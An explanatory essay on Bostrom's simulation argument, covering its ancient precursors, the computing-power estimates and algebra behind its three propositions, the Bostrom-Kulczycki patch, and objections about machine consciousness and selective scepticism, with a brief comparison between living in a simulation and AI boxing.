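# The simulation argument, and whether anyone could escape from a simulated world

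## What would it mean to be confined in a simulation?

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. If it is true, the room you are sitting in, the people you know and the stars overhead are all part of a world generated by a computer that somebody built. People often confuse the hypothesis with the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. The argument concludes that at least one of three claims must be true: almost no civilisations become able to simulate people like us, almost none choose to, or we are almost certainly simulated ourselves. It therefore leaves open whether we are simulated.

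A person can therefore accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. Someone convinced that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves before their computers are powerful enough to simulate a world can grant Bostrom every step and still believe our world is what it appears to be. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but tends to avoid naming a figure, partly because a figure would look more precise than it is. He notes that people often tell him they accept the argument and find it obvious which of the three claims is true, but they disagree about which one.

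### Older stories, and what Bostrom added

The suspicion that the world is not what it seems is much older than computers. Zhuangzi, a Daoist philosopher who lived around 300 BCE, told of dreaming that he was a butterfly and not knowing he was Zhuangzi. When he woke, he could not say whether he was a man who had dreamt of being a butterfly or a butterfly dreaming of being a man. At about the same time, Plato described prisoners chained in a cave who see only the shadows of puppets on a wall and take them for reality. One prisoner gets out, discovers the sunlit world, and returns to tell the others, who don't believe him. René Descartes, in his *Meditations* of 1641, asked how he could know that an evil demon was not deceiving him about everything he perceived. The philosopher David Chalmers retells all three stories in *Reality+* (2022) and treats a dream as a sort of virtual world without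 the computer. Plato's story is more hopeful about escape than Zhuangzi's, because the prisoner knows he has got out, whereas Zhuangzi can't tell whether he has left a dream even after waking.

Stories of this kind show, at most, that we cannot be certain. In *The Simulation Argument*, a newspaper version of his paper, Bostrom (2003) calls that result "only moderately interesting", since a person could admit the possibility and still think it far too improbable to bother with. He offered a reason to think that, under certain assumptions, this possibility is the likely one.

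Unlike Descartes, who begins with doubt and looks for something that would remove it, Bostrom begins with the world as science describes it, grants that we may be right to believe in it, and asks what it implies about future technology. As far as anyone can tell, physical law allows computers powerful enough to run an enormous number of human-like minds, even if their owners use only a tiny part of their resources to do so. If many civilisations reach that stage and some of them run such minds, simulated minds will vastly outnumber biological ones. Someone who cannot tell which kind she is should then think that she is probably simulated.

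The argument depends on the proportion of minds that are simulated. Bostrom contrasts this with the case of brains in vats. An infinite universe may well contain a few brains in vats that are fed false experiences, so perhaps nobody should say that the chance of being one is exactly zero. But as long as they are rare compared with brains in skulls, that chance gives nobody a serious reason to worry.

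A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Your credence that a fair die will land on six should be 1/6, or about 0.17. The traditional sceptic shows that your credence in being deceived should be above 0, but even one in a trillion would qualify. Bostrom wants to show that your credence in his three-part conclusion should be high. His argument alone does not settle how much of that credence should go to the part about our being simulated.

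### Minds, simulators and levels

All of this presupposes *substrate independence*, the thesis that a mind could exist on a computer as well as in a brain, given the right computational structure. Chess is a rough analogy. Two people can play the same game with wooden pieces, on a phone or by post, because the pattern of moves makes it that game, whatever the pieces are made of. Bostrom assumes the thesis, though he notes that philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists accept it widely but not universally. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, defends a view of this sort against the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who suspects that felt experience depends on living tissue itself, perhaps on electrical oscillations in neurons. On Godfrey-Smith's view, a program could represent those oscillations without producing any experience. Chalmers thinks he is probably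 wrong but allows that biological views of consciousness are serious possibilities.

Suppose that computers can run minds. Then there could be more than one level of reality, and it helps to have names for them. *Base reality* is the level that nobody is simulating. If our world is running on a machine in a laboratory, and nobody is simulating the laboratory, then the laboratory is in base reality and we are one level up from it. (Some writers turn the picture over and speak of the simulators as living "above" us. Nothing hangs on the direction.)

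The *simulators* are whoever runs the simulation, in this case the people in the laboratory. They might look like gods to us, because they made the world, could watch everything in it, and could suspend its laws or edit the memory of anyone who had noticed something odd. Bostrom insists that they would still be natural beings, subject to the laws of nature at their own level, and neither omniscient nor omnipotent in the strict sense. They might be finite. They might also be quite unlike us, but he concentrates on the case where they resemble our descendants. In that case a *posthuman civilisation*, meaning one that has most of the technology that known physical law allows, runs an *ancestor simulation*, which simulates the whole mental history of a civilisation like ours in enough detail for the people in it to be conscious. A historian in the far future would need one to watch the early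 twenty-first century happen again, with every person in it thinking and feeling.

A *nested simulation* is a simulation run inside another simulation. Suppose we build a computer that simulates a small town whose people really think and feel. If we are simulated ourselves, the town is a nested simulation, and a townsperson who somehow escaped into our world would still be inside someone else's simulation. Escaping from a simulation therefore doesn't necessarily mean reaching base reality. Bostrom suspects that deep nesting would be rare, because each new layer requires more computing power in base reality, and the simulators could intervene before a simulated civilisation used too much of it.

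### Two ways of being inside

Chalmers, in *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, an excerpt from his book published in Nautilus, defines a person as being in a simulation if her senses take their input from it and her actions have their effects in it, wherever her body is. His example is Neo, the hero of the 1999 film *The Matrix*. Neo's body lies in a pod in the ordinary world, and a cable connects his brain to a computer elsewhere. His brain was never spatially inside the simulation, but he lives in it in the sense that matters, because everything he sees comes from it and everything he does happens there.

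Someone wearing a virtual reality headset partly meets that definition, but nobody would call her confined, because she can take the headset off. An immersed person is confined when she cannot end the immersion herself, and she may not even know about it. Confinement does not require a wall, though some imaginary simulations have one. In *The Thirteenth Floor*, another film of 1999, the simulators have built only Southern California. A character who tries to drive to Nevada passes signs reading "Road closed" and then sees the mountains turn into thin green lines. Chalmers remarks that this is a poor way to design a convincing simulation. A better one would have no edge that its inhabitants could reach, and in a simulation of a whole universe a traveller could cross the galaxy without getting any closer to the outside.

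A person could be confined in a simulation in two ways, and our prospects for escape depend on which applies to us. An *immersed person*, such as Neo in *The Matrix*, has a brain or body outside the simulation and experiences it from within. A *wholly simulated person* has a mind that is itself part of the running program. (Chalmers calls these a "biosim" and a "pure sim".) The 2021 film *Free Guy* puts one of each into the same video game. A human player with an ordinary life outside the game controls Molotov Girl, while Guy is a background character who exists only as part of the program. If the company switched off its servers, the player would lose the game but continue her life outside it. Guy could not do the same, because he has no other body to wake up in and no brain that a friend could unplug.

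Neo escapes when he takes a red pill and his senses begin to respond to the world where his body has been lying all along. Guy has no body outside his simulation, so someone there would have to make a place for him. Bostrom mentions that simulators might "upload" a simulated person into their own universe and provide an artificial body. This would raise a question that doesn't arise for Neo, which is whether the person in that body would be Guy or only a copy of him.

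Bostrom's argument is mostly about people like Guy, whose brains are part of the simulation, so it offers little hope of escaping as Neo does. Bostrom finds the premise of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in tanks to produce power, ridiculous. Each immersed person like Neo requires a living brain, which somebody must supply and connect. Wholly simulated people need only a program and a computer, so a simulator could make them in bulk once the technology exists. Chalmers concludes that statistical reasoning like Bostrom's tends to support the wholly simulated version of the hypothesis. In the near future, however, he expects immersed people to be more common, because we already know how to connect a person to a simulation but don't yet know how to simulate a person.

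The simulation hypothesis could be less probable if certain views of consciousness are correct. In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) consider panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, and the related view of panqualityism, which holds that the basic features of matter are the qualities we experience, such as the redness of red. They argue that if either view is correct, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a brain in a vat. Escape would then be easy to picture, since there would be a brain to disconnect. But simulated minds could no longer be mass-produced, and their mass production was what made the hypothesis look probable.

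### Keepers and kept

Humans already confine AI systems in a similar way. *AI boxing* restricts an AI system to an environment from which it can affect the outside world only through channels its keepers allow. A boxed system might propose a new drug to human scientists, who would run the trials themselves and decide whether any patient should receive it.

Wood (2023), in *Bursting out of Confinement*, follows the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy in comparing life in a simulation to AI boxing. If the simulation hypothesis is true, the simulators confine us as we confine a machine in AI boxing. In both cases the keepers control what reaches the inhabitant and what gets out.

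Two questions matter most to anyone who might be confined in a simulation. The first is whether we are likely to be in one, or merely unable to rule it out. The second is whether we could leave if we were, and whether leaving even makes sense for a person who may be part of the program.

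## How does Bostrom's argument work?

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, first asks whether a posthuman civilisation would have the resources to simulate people like us in large numbers. He concludes that it would, and uses a little algebra to show that at least one of his three propositions must therefore be true. To get from "nearly everyone is simulated" to "you are probably simulated", he also needs a principle about what to believe when you don't know which of many people you are.

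### The cost of simulating everyone who has lived

Bostrom measures computing power in operations, which are elementary steps such as adding two numbers. Nobody knows how many operations a second it would take to reproduce the workings of a human brain, but he offers two estimates. The first is based on the retina, at the back of the eye, because researchers understood how some of its tissue sharpens contrast and had reproduced that function on a computer. Scaling up from that tissue gives about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) operations a second for the whole brain. The second is based on the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, and how often they fire. It gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Simulating the inner workings of each synapse might take more operations, though Bostrom also expects reductions, because the brain seems to use a lot of redundant tissue to make up for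 unreliable parts.

The cost of a whole history is then a matter of multiplication. Bostrom takes 100 billion humans, gives each of them 50 years of life at 30 million seconds a year, and arrives at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for the entire mental history of humankind. (His factors actually multiply to between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷, more than ten times as much. The slip is harmless, because the argument has far more room to spare than that.)

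Bostrom compares this requirement with a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. He prefers this figure to more exotic ones because it assumes only known design principles. The physicist Seth Lloyd's theoretical upper limit for a one-kilogram computer is far higher, at 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Even at the more cautious 10⁴², the planet-mass computer could simulate all of human mental history in a millionth of a second, or about 15 millionths with the multiplication corrected. A posthuman civilisation might own a great many such computers. Bostrom says the argument works equally well if nobody builds the first one for hundreds of thousands of years.

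This estimate covers brains and almost nothing else. Bostrom agrees that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible unless someone discovers radically new physics. But a simulator only has to stop the inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. The simulation can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, since nobody looks at it. It can store a distant galaxy in compressed form, with just the properties that our telescopes detect. When a biologist uses an electron microscope, the program can fill in what she is about to see, because the simulators can tell from her simulated brain where she is about to look. Bostrom compares this to computer games, which typically draw only what a player can see and may generate new terrain as she walks into it. Generating sensory input, at most about 10⁸ bits a second, also takes very little computation compared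 with simulating the brain that receives it.

Computers are an exception because we design them to use microscopic events that nobody watches, and then we check the results. A simulator may therefore have to track every computer in our world down to its individual logic elements. Bostrom thinks a posthuman civilisation would easily have enough computing power to do this for the computers we have now, but he adds that our machines might eventually take more computing power to simulate than our brains.

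The estimate also leaves out the labour of writing the program. Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, a draft mostly about the mathematics, complains that Bostrom's shortcuts save computing power but make the software much harder to write. Somebody has to specify exactly when an observer would notice that a piece of physics had been simplified, and Wehr doubts that even superintelligent program generators could avoid that work. He may be right about the first simulation, but running it again takes mostly computing power. If writing it is so hard that almost nobody ever does it, that would be a reason to accept one of Bostrom's first two propositions, and his three-part conclusion would still hold.

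### From computing power to three propositions

The algebra needs five quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our technological level that survive to become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, or that contain individuals who are interested and can pay for them.
- N is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilisation runs.
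- H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.
- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

Take an average civilisation. It contains H unsimulated people. Most civilisations may run no simulations and a few may run vast numbers, but the average number per civilisation is f_P × f_I × N. Each simulation replays a whole history and so contains another H people. There are therefore f_P f_I N H simulated people for every H unsimulated ones, and their share of the total is

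f_sim = f_P f_I N H / (f_P f_I N H + H).

Since H appears in every term, it cancels:

f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1).

The product f_P f_I N is now the number of simulated people for each unsimulated person. Suppose that each interested civilisation runs a million ancestor simulations, which would take the planet-sized computer about one second in total on Bostrom's figures. Suppose also that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.1) and that one posthuman civilisation in a hundred is interested (f_I = 0.01). The product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, so f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. About 99.9% of people are therefore simulated, even though only one civilisation in 1,000 runs any simulations.

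If everything else stays the same but only one posthuman civilisation in a hundred million is interested (f_I = 0.00000001), the product falls to 0.001, and f_sim is 0.001/1.001, or about 0.001. About one person in a thousand is then simulated, because almost no civilisation that could run simulations does so.

If N is enormous and neither f_P nor f_I is small enough to offset it, then f_P f_I N is also enormous and f_sim is close to 1. So either f_P is close to 0 (proposition 1), or f_I is close to 0 (proposition 2), or f_sim is close to 1 (proposition 3).

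The larger N is, the closer to 0 either f_P or f_I has to be to avoid the third proposition. If N were a million simulations per interested civilisation, and f_P and f_I were both one in a thousand, only half of all people would be simulated. If N were a trillion, the same two fractions would give a million simulated people for every unsimulated one. This is why the estimate of computing power matters so much.

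The argument assumes that the numbers of simulated and unsimulated people are finite. In an infinite universe there might be infinitely many of both, and then the fraction who are simulated is undefined. Bostrom suggests imagining a sphere around the computer in base reality that runs our simulation, and finding the value that the fraction inside it approaches as the sphere grows. He points out that scientists need some such measure anyway, because if the universe is so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere, a theory can make predictions only by specifying which observations are typical.

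### From a fraction to a credence

Suppose you learned that 99.9% of people with experiences like ours are simulated. Nothing in the algebra settles what you should then believe about yourself. For that, Bostrom uses what he calls a "bland" indifference principle: if a fraction x of people like you are simulated, and nothing tells you which you are, your credence in being simulated should be x. In symbols,

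Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x,

where Cr stands for credence, SIM is the claim that you are in a simulation, and the vertical bar means "given that".

The principle is easiest to accept when the other people have exactly the same experiences as you, because then nothing in your experience could favour one answer over another. Bostrom also needs it to hold for people who are only broadly like you, with their own memories and lives, and he defends this with an analogy from genetics.

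Bostrom argues that if we knew what fraction of people were simulated, and knew of nothing that would make their experiences differ from those of unsimulated people, our credence that we are simulated should equal that fraction. For comparison, suppose 30% of the population carry a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, a part of the genome with no known function. The sequence has no effect on anyone's body or behaviour and isn't correlated with any other known trait. If you have never been tested, your credence that you carry it should surely be 0.3. It doesn't matter that the carriers lead different lives from everyone else, because none of the differences has anything to do with the sequence. Weatherson disagrees with Bostrom. In *Are You a Sim?*, he tries five readings of the principle and finds that none of them does what Bostrom's argument needs.

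Bostrom also appeals to betting. If 999 in every 1,000 people are simulated, then 999 in 1,000 win if everyone bets that they are simulated, and only one wins if everyone bets that they aren't. Bostrom gives the same answer to people who suggest that we might live very early in history, before anyone has built the simulations. This objection took up half of his long conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2019. We might be early, but it also seems to simulated people that they live before the first simulations. If everyone in that position guessed that they really were early, almost all of them would be wrong.

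Finally, he asks what happens to your credence that you are simulated as the simulated share of people rises from 98% to 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.9999%. At 100% you can deduce that you are simulated, so your credence must be 1. It would be odd for your credence to stay low as the share rose, then jump to 1 when the last unsimulated person disappeared. A credence that didn't depend on the share at all would therefore be hard to defend, though this doesn't prove that the credence must always equal the share.

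Bostrom's indifference principle is much narrower than the version associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which has you spread your credence evenly over any set of hypotheses when you have no evidence favouring one of them. Laplace's version runs into contradictions such as Bertrand's paradox, in which equally natural ways of dividing up the same possibilities give different probabilities, so philosophers have good reason to be wary of indifference principles. Someone who knew nothing about simulations could not use Bostrom's principle to conclude that her chance of being in one is 50% just because there are two possibilities. She would first need to know what share of people are simulated.

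Bostrom's principle applies only when you have no information about which group you belong to. This makes it different from the assumption behind the doomsday argument, a controversial piece of reasoning about how long humanity will last. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If many trillions more were still to come, we would be among the very first, which would be a strange coincidence if each of us were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Proponents conclude that those trillions will probably never be born. To reach that conclusion, they treat you as a random draw from past, present and future people, even though you know that you live in the early twenty-first century.

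A simulator might save computing power by simulating one person in full and making everyone else a shadow who merely looks conscious. By the same counting, you should suspect that you are that person only if one-person simulations vastly outnumber ancestor simulations. An ancestor simulation contains about 100 billion people, so there would have to be about 100 billion one-person simulations for each ancestor simulation before most simulated people lived in them. Bostrom adds that convincing shadows might not take much less computing power than real people, and that it may be impossible for anything to behave exactly like a person without being conscious.

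Together, the algebra and the principle imply that you cannot reasonably believe both that our descendants will probably run huge numbers of ancestor simulations and that we are probably in base reality. Many people hold both beliefs without noticing the conflict. If we ever ran such simulations ourselves, we would have strong evidence against the first two propositions and would have to conclude that we are simulated too.

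### What the first two propositions require

For proposition 1 to be true, something must stop nearly every civilisation at our level, including those with better luck or judgement than ours. A danger that destroyed nine in ten would not be enough, because in the first worked case one in ten survives and nearly everyone is still simulated. Bostrom thinks the most likely cause is some powerful and dangerous technology, such as a swarm of self-replicating nanobots that feed on organic matter, which someone malicious could build and release. If almost no civilisation gets past such dangers, we should expect to fail too, since we know of nothing that makes us special. That need not happen soon, because humanity could stay near its present level for a very long time before dying out. Civilisation could also collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely.

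Proposition 2 is that almost none of the civilisations that survive and could run ancestor simulations choose to do so. In the second worked case, only one posthuman civilisation in a hundred million was interested. If one in ten thousand were interested instead, about 91% of people would be simulated.

It is easy to think of reasons to run a simulation. Katsamakas (2023), in *Business models for the simulation hypothesis*, suggests historical research, teaching, entertainment, museum exhibits, and data for training machine-learning systems, and imagines companies that sell subscriptions to simulated worlds. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) suggests that simulators might raise minds like ours to prepare them for work outside the simulation, as engineers already do with agents they train in simulated worlds. Katsamakas also thinks the simulation hypothesis is less likely because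 running a universe for fifteen billion years would be a very poor use of time. This objection is weak against ancestor simulations, which need to cover only the period when people existed. A planet-sized computer could finish one in a fraction of a second.

Posthumans might abstain from running ancestor simulations because they consider it wrong to create people who will suffer. Bostrom doubts that this is obvious, since we usually regard the existence of humanity as a great good despite the suffering in its history. Wehr, by contrast, says he would support pre-emptive military action against any institution planning an ancestor simulation, because it would involve the prolonged torture of sentient people. But even if every posthuman civilisation came to share his view, proposition 2 would hold only if they also enforced it so well that nobody could run simulations in secret.

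Posthumans might instead lose interest in running simulations. They may already understand history so well that a simulation would teach them nothing, and they may consider games an inefficient way to get pleasure when they can stimulate the brain's reward centres directly. Almost every individual with enough resources, in almost every civilisation, would have to lack interest. Bostrom infers that if proposition 2 is true, posthuman societies must be very unlike ours, with no fairly wealthy people who have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them.

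Civilisations might also avoid running simulations out of fear. A civilisation that runs simulations may itself be simulated, and its simulators might shut it down to stop the computing demands from multiplying. The philosopher Preston Greene raises this danger in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, and Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, uses it to argue that proposition 2 is true. Bostrom replies that the fear would have to deter almost every civilisation. If even a tiny fraction of civilisations cared more about their simulations than about the risk, or failed to restrain a few reckless members, most people like us could still be simulated.

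This reply applies to every reason for abstaining, which makes proposition 2 very demanding. The proposition could still be true. We have never met a posthuman, and a near-universal change of mind may look less strange to those who have become posthuman. In a reply published by Schwitzgebel (2011) as *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom recommends diffidence about our ability to work out what posthumans would want, though not necessarily despair.

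### The gap in the algebra

The derivation has a flaw that went unnoticed for years. H cancelled because Bostrom used one average for two different groups. The unsimulated people come from all civilisations, but the simulated people are copies only of those who lived in the civilisations that run simulations. If those civilisations tend to have much smaller populations before they become posthuman, the cancellation is a mistake. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, found the gap and proposed two ways to close it. (Marcin Kulczycki is a mathematician.)

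A universe with just two civilisations illustrates the problem. The small one has a billion (10⁹) people before it becomes posthuman, and it then runs 1,000 simulations of its own history. The large one has 10¹⁵ people, never becomes posthuman, and runs no simulations. Half of the civilisations become posthuman and all of those run 1,000 simulations, so the formula gives 500/501, or about 0.998, as the fraction of people who are simulated. But the simulations contain 1,000 × 10⁹ = 10¹² people, while slightly more than 10¹⁵ people live outside them, so the true fraction is about 0.001. If 1,000 counts as a large number of simulations, all three propositions are false in this universe, which Bostrom's argument was supposed to make impossible.

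Bostrom and Kulczycki's first repair adds the assumption that civilisations that run few or no simulations do not have astronomically larger populations, on average, than civilisations that run many. They suggest a factor of a million as the limit. Suppose simulating civilisations typically have 100 billion people before they become posthuman. The others would need to average more than 10¹⁷ people to exceed the limit. Even a steady population of 20 billion would take five million generations, or some 100 million years, to reach that total, and a species would probably die out or become posthuman long before then.

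But the large civilisation in the example has exactly a million times as many people as the small one, so the example is within the limit and the formula still fails. It fails because 1,000 simulations are too few to make up for that difference. If the small civilisation ran a trillion simulations, there would be 10²¹ simulated people and 10¹⁵ unsimulated ones, and the simulated fraction would be about 0.999999.

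Wehr found an error in Bostrom and Kulczycki's proof. Unless N is at least a trillion, the proof puts a much tighter limit on the population difference than their text does. He also calculated how many simulations the millionfold limit requires. In an unfavourable case, one civilisation in 100 becomes posthuman and one in 100 of those runs many simulations, so for each civilisation that does, 9,999 do not. If each of these 9,999 is a million times as populous as the simulating civilisation, that civilisation must run about 990 billion ancestor simulations before 99% of all people are simulated.

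The planet-sized computer could do that in eleven and a half days on Bostrom's printed figures, or in under six months with his multiplication corrected, so a posthuman civilisation could do it. Wehr complains that proposition 2 now means much less than it seemed to, because a civilisation that ran 100 billion ancestor simulations and then stopped would count as one that did not run a "significant number". This is a fair criticism of the wording, and it is strongest for someone who takes millionfold differences in population seriously. If the two kinds of civilisation are about the same size, the requirement drops to 990,000 simulations.

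Wehr also offers a more modest version of the argument that needs far fewer simulations. Suppose that most posthuman civilisations run at least 200 ancestor simulations, and that people in our position are at least as common in the histories of those civilisations as in those of other civilisations. Then either humanity has at least a 99% chance of never becoming posthuman, or we are more likely than not to be simulated. Wehr suspects, however, that most posthuman civilisations would not run even 200.

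The second repair uses what we know about our place in history. We live near the beginning of the computer age, and a civilisation has only one such beginning, whether it lasts for a few thousand years or 100 million. Bostrom and Kulczycki make this precise by ranking people by how close their births were to the creation of the first processor that could run at one megahertz. At most one person in any history can have a given rank, such as billionth closest, however many people the history contains.

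Suppose that each history in the example contains exactly one person with your rank. Then there are two such people outside simulations, one in each civilisation, and 1,000 inside them. The fraction of simulated people among those who share your position is 1,000/1,002, or about 0.998, the figure that the original formula gave. The extra population of the large civilisation no longer matters, because nearly all of those people live at a time very unlike ours and you already know that you aren't one of them. (Anyone who accepts the doomsday argument could use it as a third repair, since it makes enormous future populations improbable, but Bostrom and Kulczycki prefer not to rely on it.)

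This repair works only if we have no other information about ourselves showing that we are probably not simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki give a hypothetical example, in which we have reason to think that every simulating civilisation learns to simulate people within a year of building its first one-megahertz processor, and that it shuts down any simulation whose inhabitants take longer. We have had such processors for decades and still cannot simulate people, so we would then have evidence that we are not in a simulation. They know of no actual evidence of this kind.

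Wehr thinks they gave up the search too soon. We know that we live on a single planet, among nations with enough nuclear weapons to destroy it. If civilisations in that situation usually wipe themselves out, their inhabitants are less likely to appear in simulations than people near the start of the computer age in general. We should then be less confident that we are simulated, but only because we have become more confident that civilisations like ours destroy themselves, which is Bostrom's first proposition.

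## Which steps of the argument can be denied?

To reject Bostrom's argument, rather than choose among his three propositions, you have to deny one of his assumptions. Critics have mostly challenged three: that a computer could have a conscious mind, that we can trust what we know about computing power, and that your credence in being simulated should match the fraction of people who are simulated.

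### Could a simulated brain be conscious?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, and he saw no reason to expect a simulated brain to produce a mind. In his best-known thought experiment, the Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up which symbols to pass back. His answers would convince a native speaker that he knows the language, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that following formal rules, which is all a computer does when it runs a program, isn't enough for understanding.

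The comparison with rain works only if consciousness is like wetness, which simulated rain doesn't produce. But simulating some activities also performs them. A pocket calculator simulated on a laptop really adds, and a simulated chess player can really beat you at chess. We therefore need an independent reason to group consciousness with either rain or arithmetic.

Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, offers a reason to think that simulating a brain would not produce consciousness, just as simulating rain does not make anything wet. According to IIT, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, not on what the system computes. The parts of an ordinary digital computer are logic gates and memory cells, and their wiring is the same whether the machine is simulating a brain or preparing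 a tax return. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) discusses a 2024 argument by Findlay and colleagues that a stored-program computer can reproduce everything another system does and still, if IIT is right, lack its experience. IIT allows for conscious machines, but their hardware would need the right physical structure, which an ordinary computer would not gain by running a particular program.

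Chalmers argues for the opposite view with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every incoming signal exactly as the neurons did, until your whole brain is silicon. Your behavior therefore stays normal throughout. If silicon can't support experience, yours must have disappeared along the way. If it vanished all at once, then a single neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, then halfway through you would look at a ripe tomato and see a washed-out pink, while sincerely believing that you saw bright red. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone whose mind was otherwise working properly could be so wrong about her own experience.

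In another version, the surgeons leave part of your brain in place beside a silicon copy and fit a switch between them. If the two produced different experiences, the colour you experience when looking at the tomato would change each time you flicked the switch. You wouldn't notice, because every process that leads you to notice things would carry on as before. Chalmers concludes that experience depends on how a brain is organised and not on what it is made of.

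This is a good argument against the view that neurons matter simply because they are alive. It is less effective if experience depends on electrical oscillations in living tissue, because a chip that only passed on a neuron's signals would leave out part of what the neuron did. A defender of IIT can also accept that experience might fade without anyone noticing. Even if the argument succeeds, it only shows that a brain made of chips wired together like neurons would be conscious, whereas Bostrom needs a program running on a planet-sized computer to produce consciousness.

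Kanai and Ma try to specify what such a program would have to do. A climate model represents a storm only because people read its numbers as temperatures and pressures. Someone could also read a rock's changing states as a philosopher's thoughts, but hardly anyone thinks that would make the rock conscious. Kanai and Ma therefore require the states of the computation to be real differences inside the machine. Each state must affect what the machine does next and respond in a regular way when somebody interferes with it. They call their position intrinsic computational functionalism.

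They illustrate it with a tiny system, which they don't claim is conscious. It stores two binary digits, x and y, and receives another, u, at each step. The new x is the old y. The new y is 1 if the old x and u differ, and 0 if they are the same. An observer sees only x. An engineer could build this system in several ways:

- as a loop, with two registers that the machine overwrites at every step;
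- as a long one-way circuit, with fresh components for every step;
- as a table that lists the correct output for every possible series of inputs.

Nobody could tell these machines apart from the outside, at least until the one-way circuit ran out of components. But suppose you reach inside and hold y at 1. In the looping machine, you fix a single register, and x is 1 from the next step onwards. In the one-way circuit, you have to fix a separate component for every step. The table has no part that is y, so you can't hold y at 1 there.

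If consciousness depends on internal organisation of this kind, then anything with the same organisation has the same conscious properties, even if we call it a simulation. Kanai and Ma prove this formally, though they admit that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. They don't prove that consciousness does depend on organisation, but they do show that "it's only a simulation" is not in itself a reason to deny that something is conscious. A critic has to say what the simulation lacks. Searle appeals to the causal powers of the brain without saying which ones matter. IIT is more specific, because it identifies a physical structure that an ordinary computer lacks. Kanai and Ma reply that outsiders choose to treat logic gates as the computer's basic parts, and that a machine might be conscious at a coarser level of description. They don't claim to have refuted IIT's postulate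 that each system can be conscious at only one level.

Their requirement could also increase the computation a simulation needs. If a simulator saved computing power by replacing part of a simulated brain with a table of responses, the simulated person might behave exactly as a conscious person would but feel nothing. Bostrom's lower estimate of the computation a brain needs, which he scaled up from the retina, may therefore be too low for a conscious brain. But even if conscious brains took a million times as much computation as his highest estimate, the planet-sized computer would, by his own figures, need only about a second to simulate the whole mental history of humankind.

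If Searle is right and no computer can be conscious, you know that you aren't a wholly simulated person, because you are conscious. Bostrom's three-part conclusion would then no longer follow, because nearly every civilisation could become posthuman and try to run ancestor simulations, yet produce only programs that behave like people and feel nothing. This would be an example of what Chalmers calls a "sim blocker", which is anything that prevents large numbers of simulated people from existing. A weaker conclusion survives, that either computers can't be conscious or at least one of Bostrom's three propositions is true.

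Even if computers can't sustain consciousness, you could still be an immersed person. *Innocence Lost*, a response to Bostrom's argument, claims by his summary that we may well be living simulated lives even then. But Bostrom's arithmetic gives this possibility little support, because each immersed person needs a living brain. Unless simulators could speed those brains up, a fifty-year life would take fifty years. Simulators might replay our history this way once out of curiosity, but the estimate of computing power gives no reason to think they would do it a million times.

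### Can we trust the evidence if we might be simulated?

Bostrom's estimate of computing power depends on physics that we learned by studying the world around us. If that world is simulated, somebody may have invented its physics, so it seems odd to rely on that physics when arguing that we are probably simulated.

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, develops this worry into a charge that Bostrom doubts some of our beliefs and trusts others without a good reason for the difference. He sets out three claims that can't all be true:

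- **Good Evidence:** scientific evidence supports claims about the physical limits of computation.
- **Impoverished Evidence:** nothing we know counts for or against our being simulated, so we have no evidence even that our hands are real human hands.
- **Parity of Evidence:** we know at least as much about our own bodies as we do about the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs Good Evidence to show that posthumans could run enormous numbers of simulations. He also needs Impoverished Evidence, because his indifference principle applies only when you have no other evidence. He therefore has to reject Parity of Evidence, which is hard to do because it would be strange to know how fast a planet-mass computer could run but not know whether you have hands.

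If Bostrom accepted that we have evidence of real hands, he would have to count that evidence against our being simulated. He could keep his claim about civilisations, but you could no longer infer from it what to believe about yourself.

Bostrom answers the general worry in his FAQ, and he considers Birch's objection similar. He argues that at least one of his three propositions is true whether or not we are simulated. If we are, the third is true, whatever physics is like outside the simulation. If we aren't, our evidence is what it appears to be, and the original argument applies.

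This saves a three-part conclusion, but only if the third part says that we are simulated, rather than that most people are. Birch points out that if you are simulated, computing might be much harder in the outside world than it appears to be in yours. The simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy just to run you. Simulated people would then be rare, even though you would be one of them.

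Birch also denies that this version of the argument establishes how confident you should be that you are simulated. He alters Bostrom's junk-DNA example. You are told that 60% of people carry a certain sequence, but also that only non-carriers are reliably told the true figure. If you are a carrier, the true figure could be anything. Birch sees no reason why your credence that you are a carrier should be at least 0.6. You have reason to trust the figure only if you already had reason to think you were a non-carrier, and in that case you have other evidence and shouldn't be relying on an indifference principle at all.

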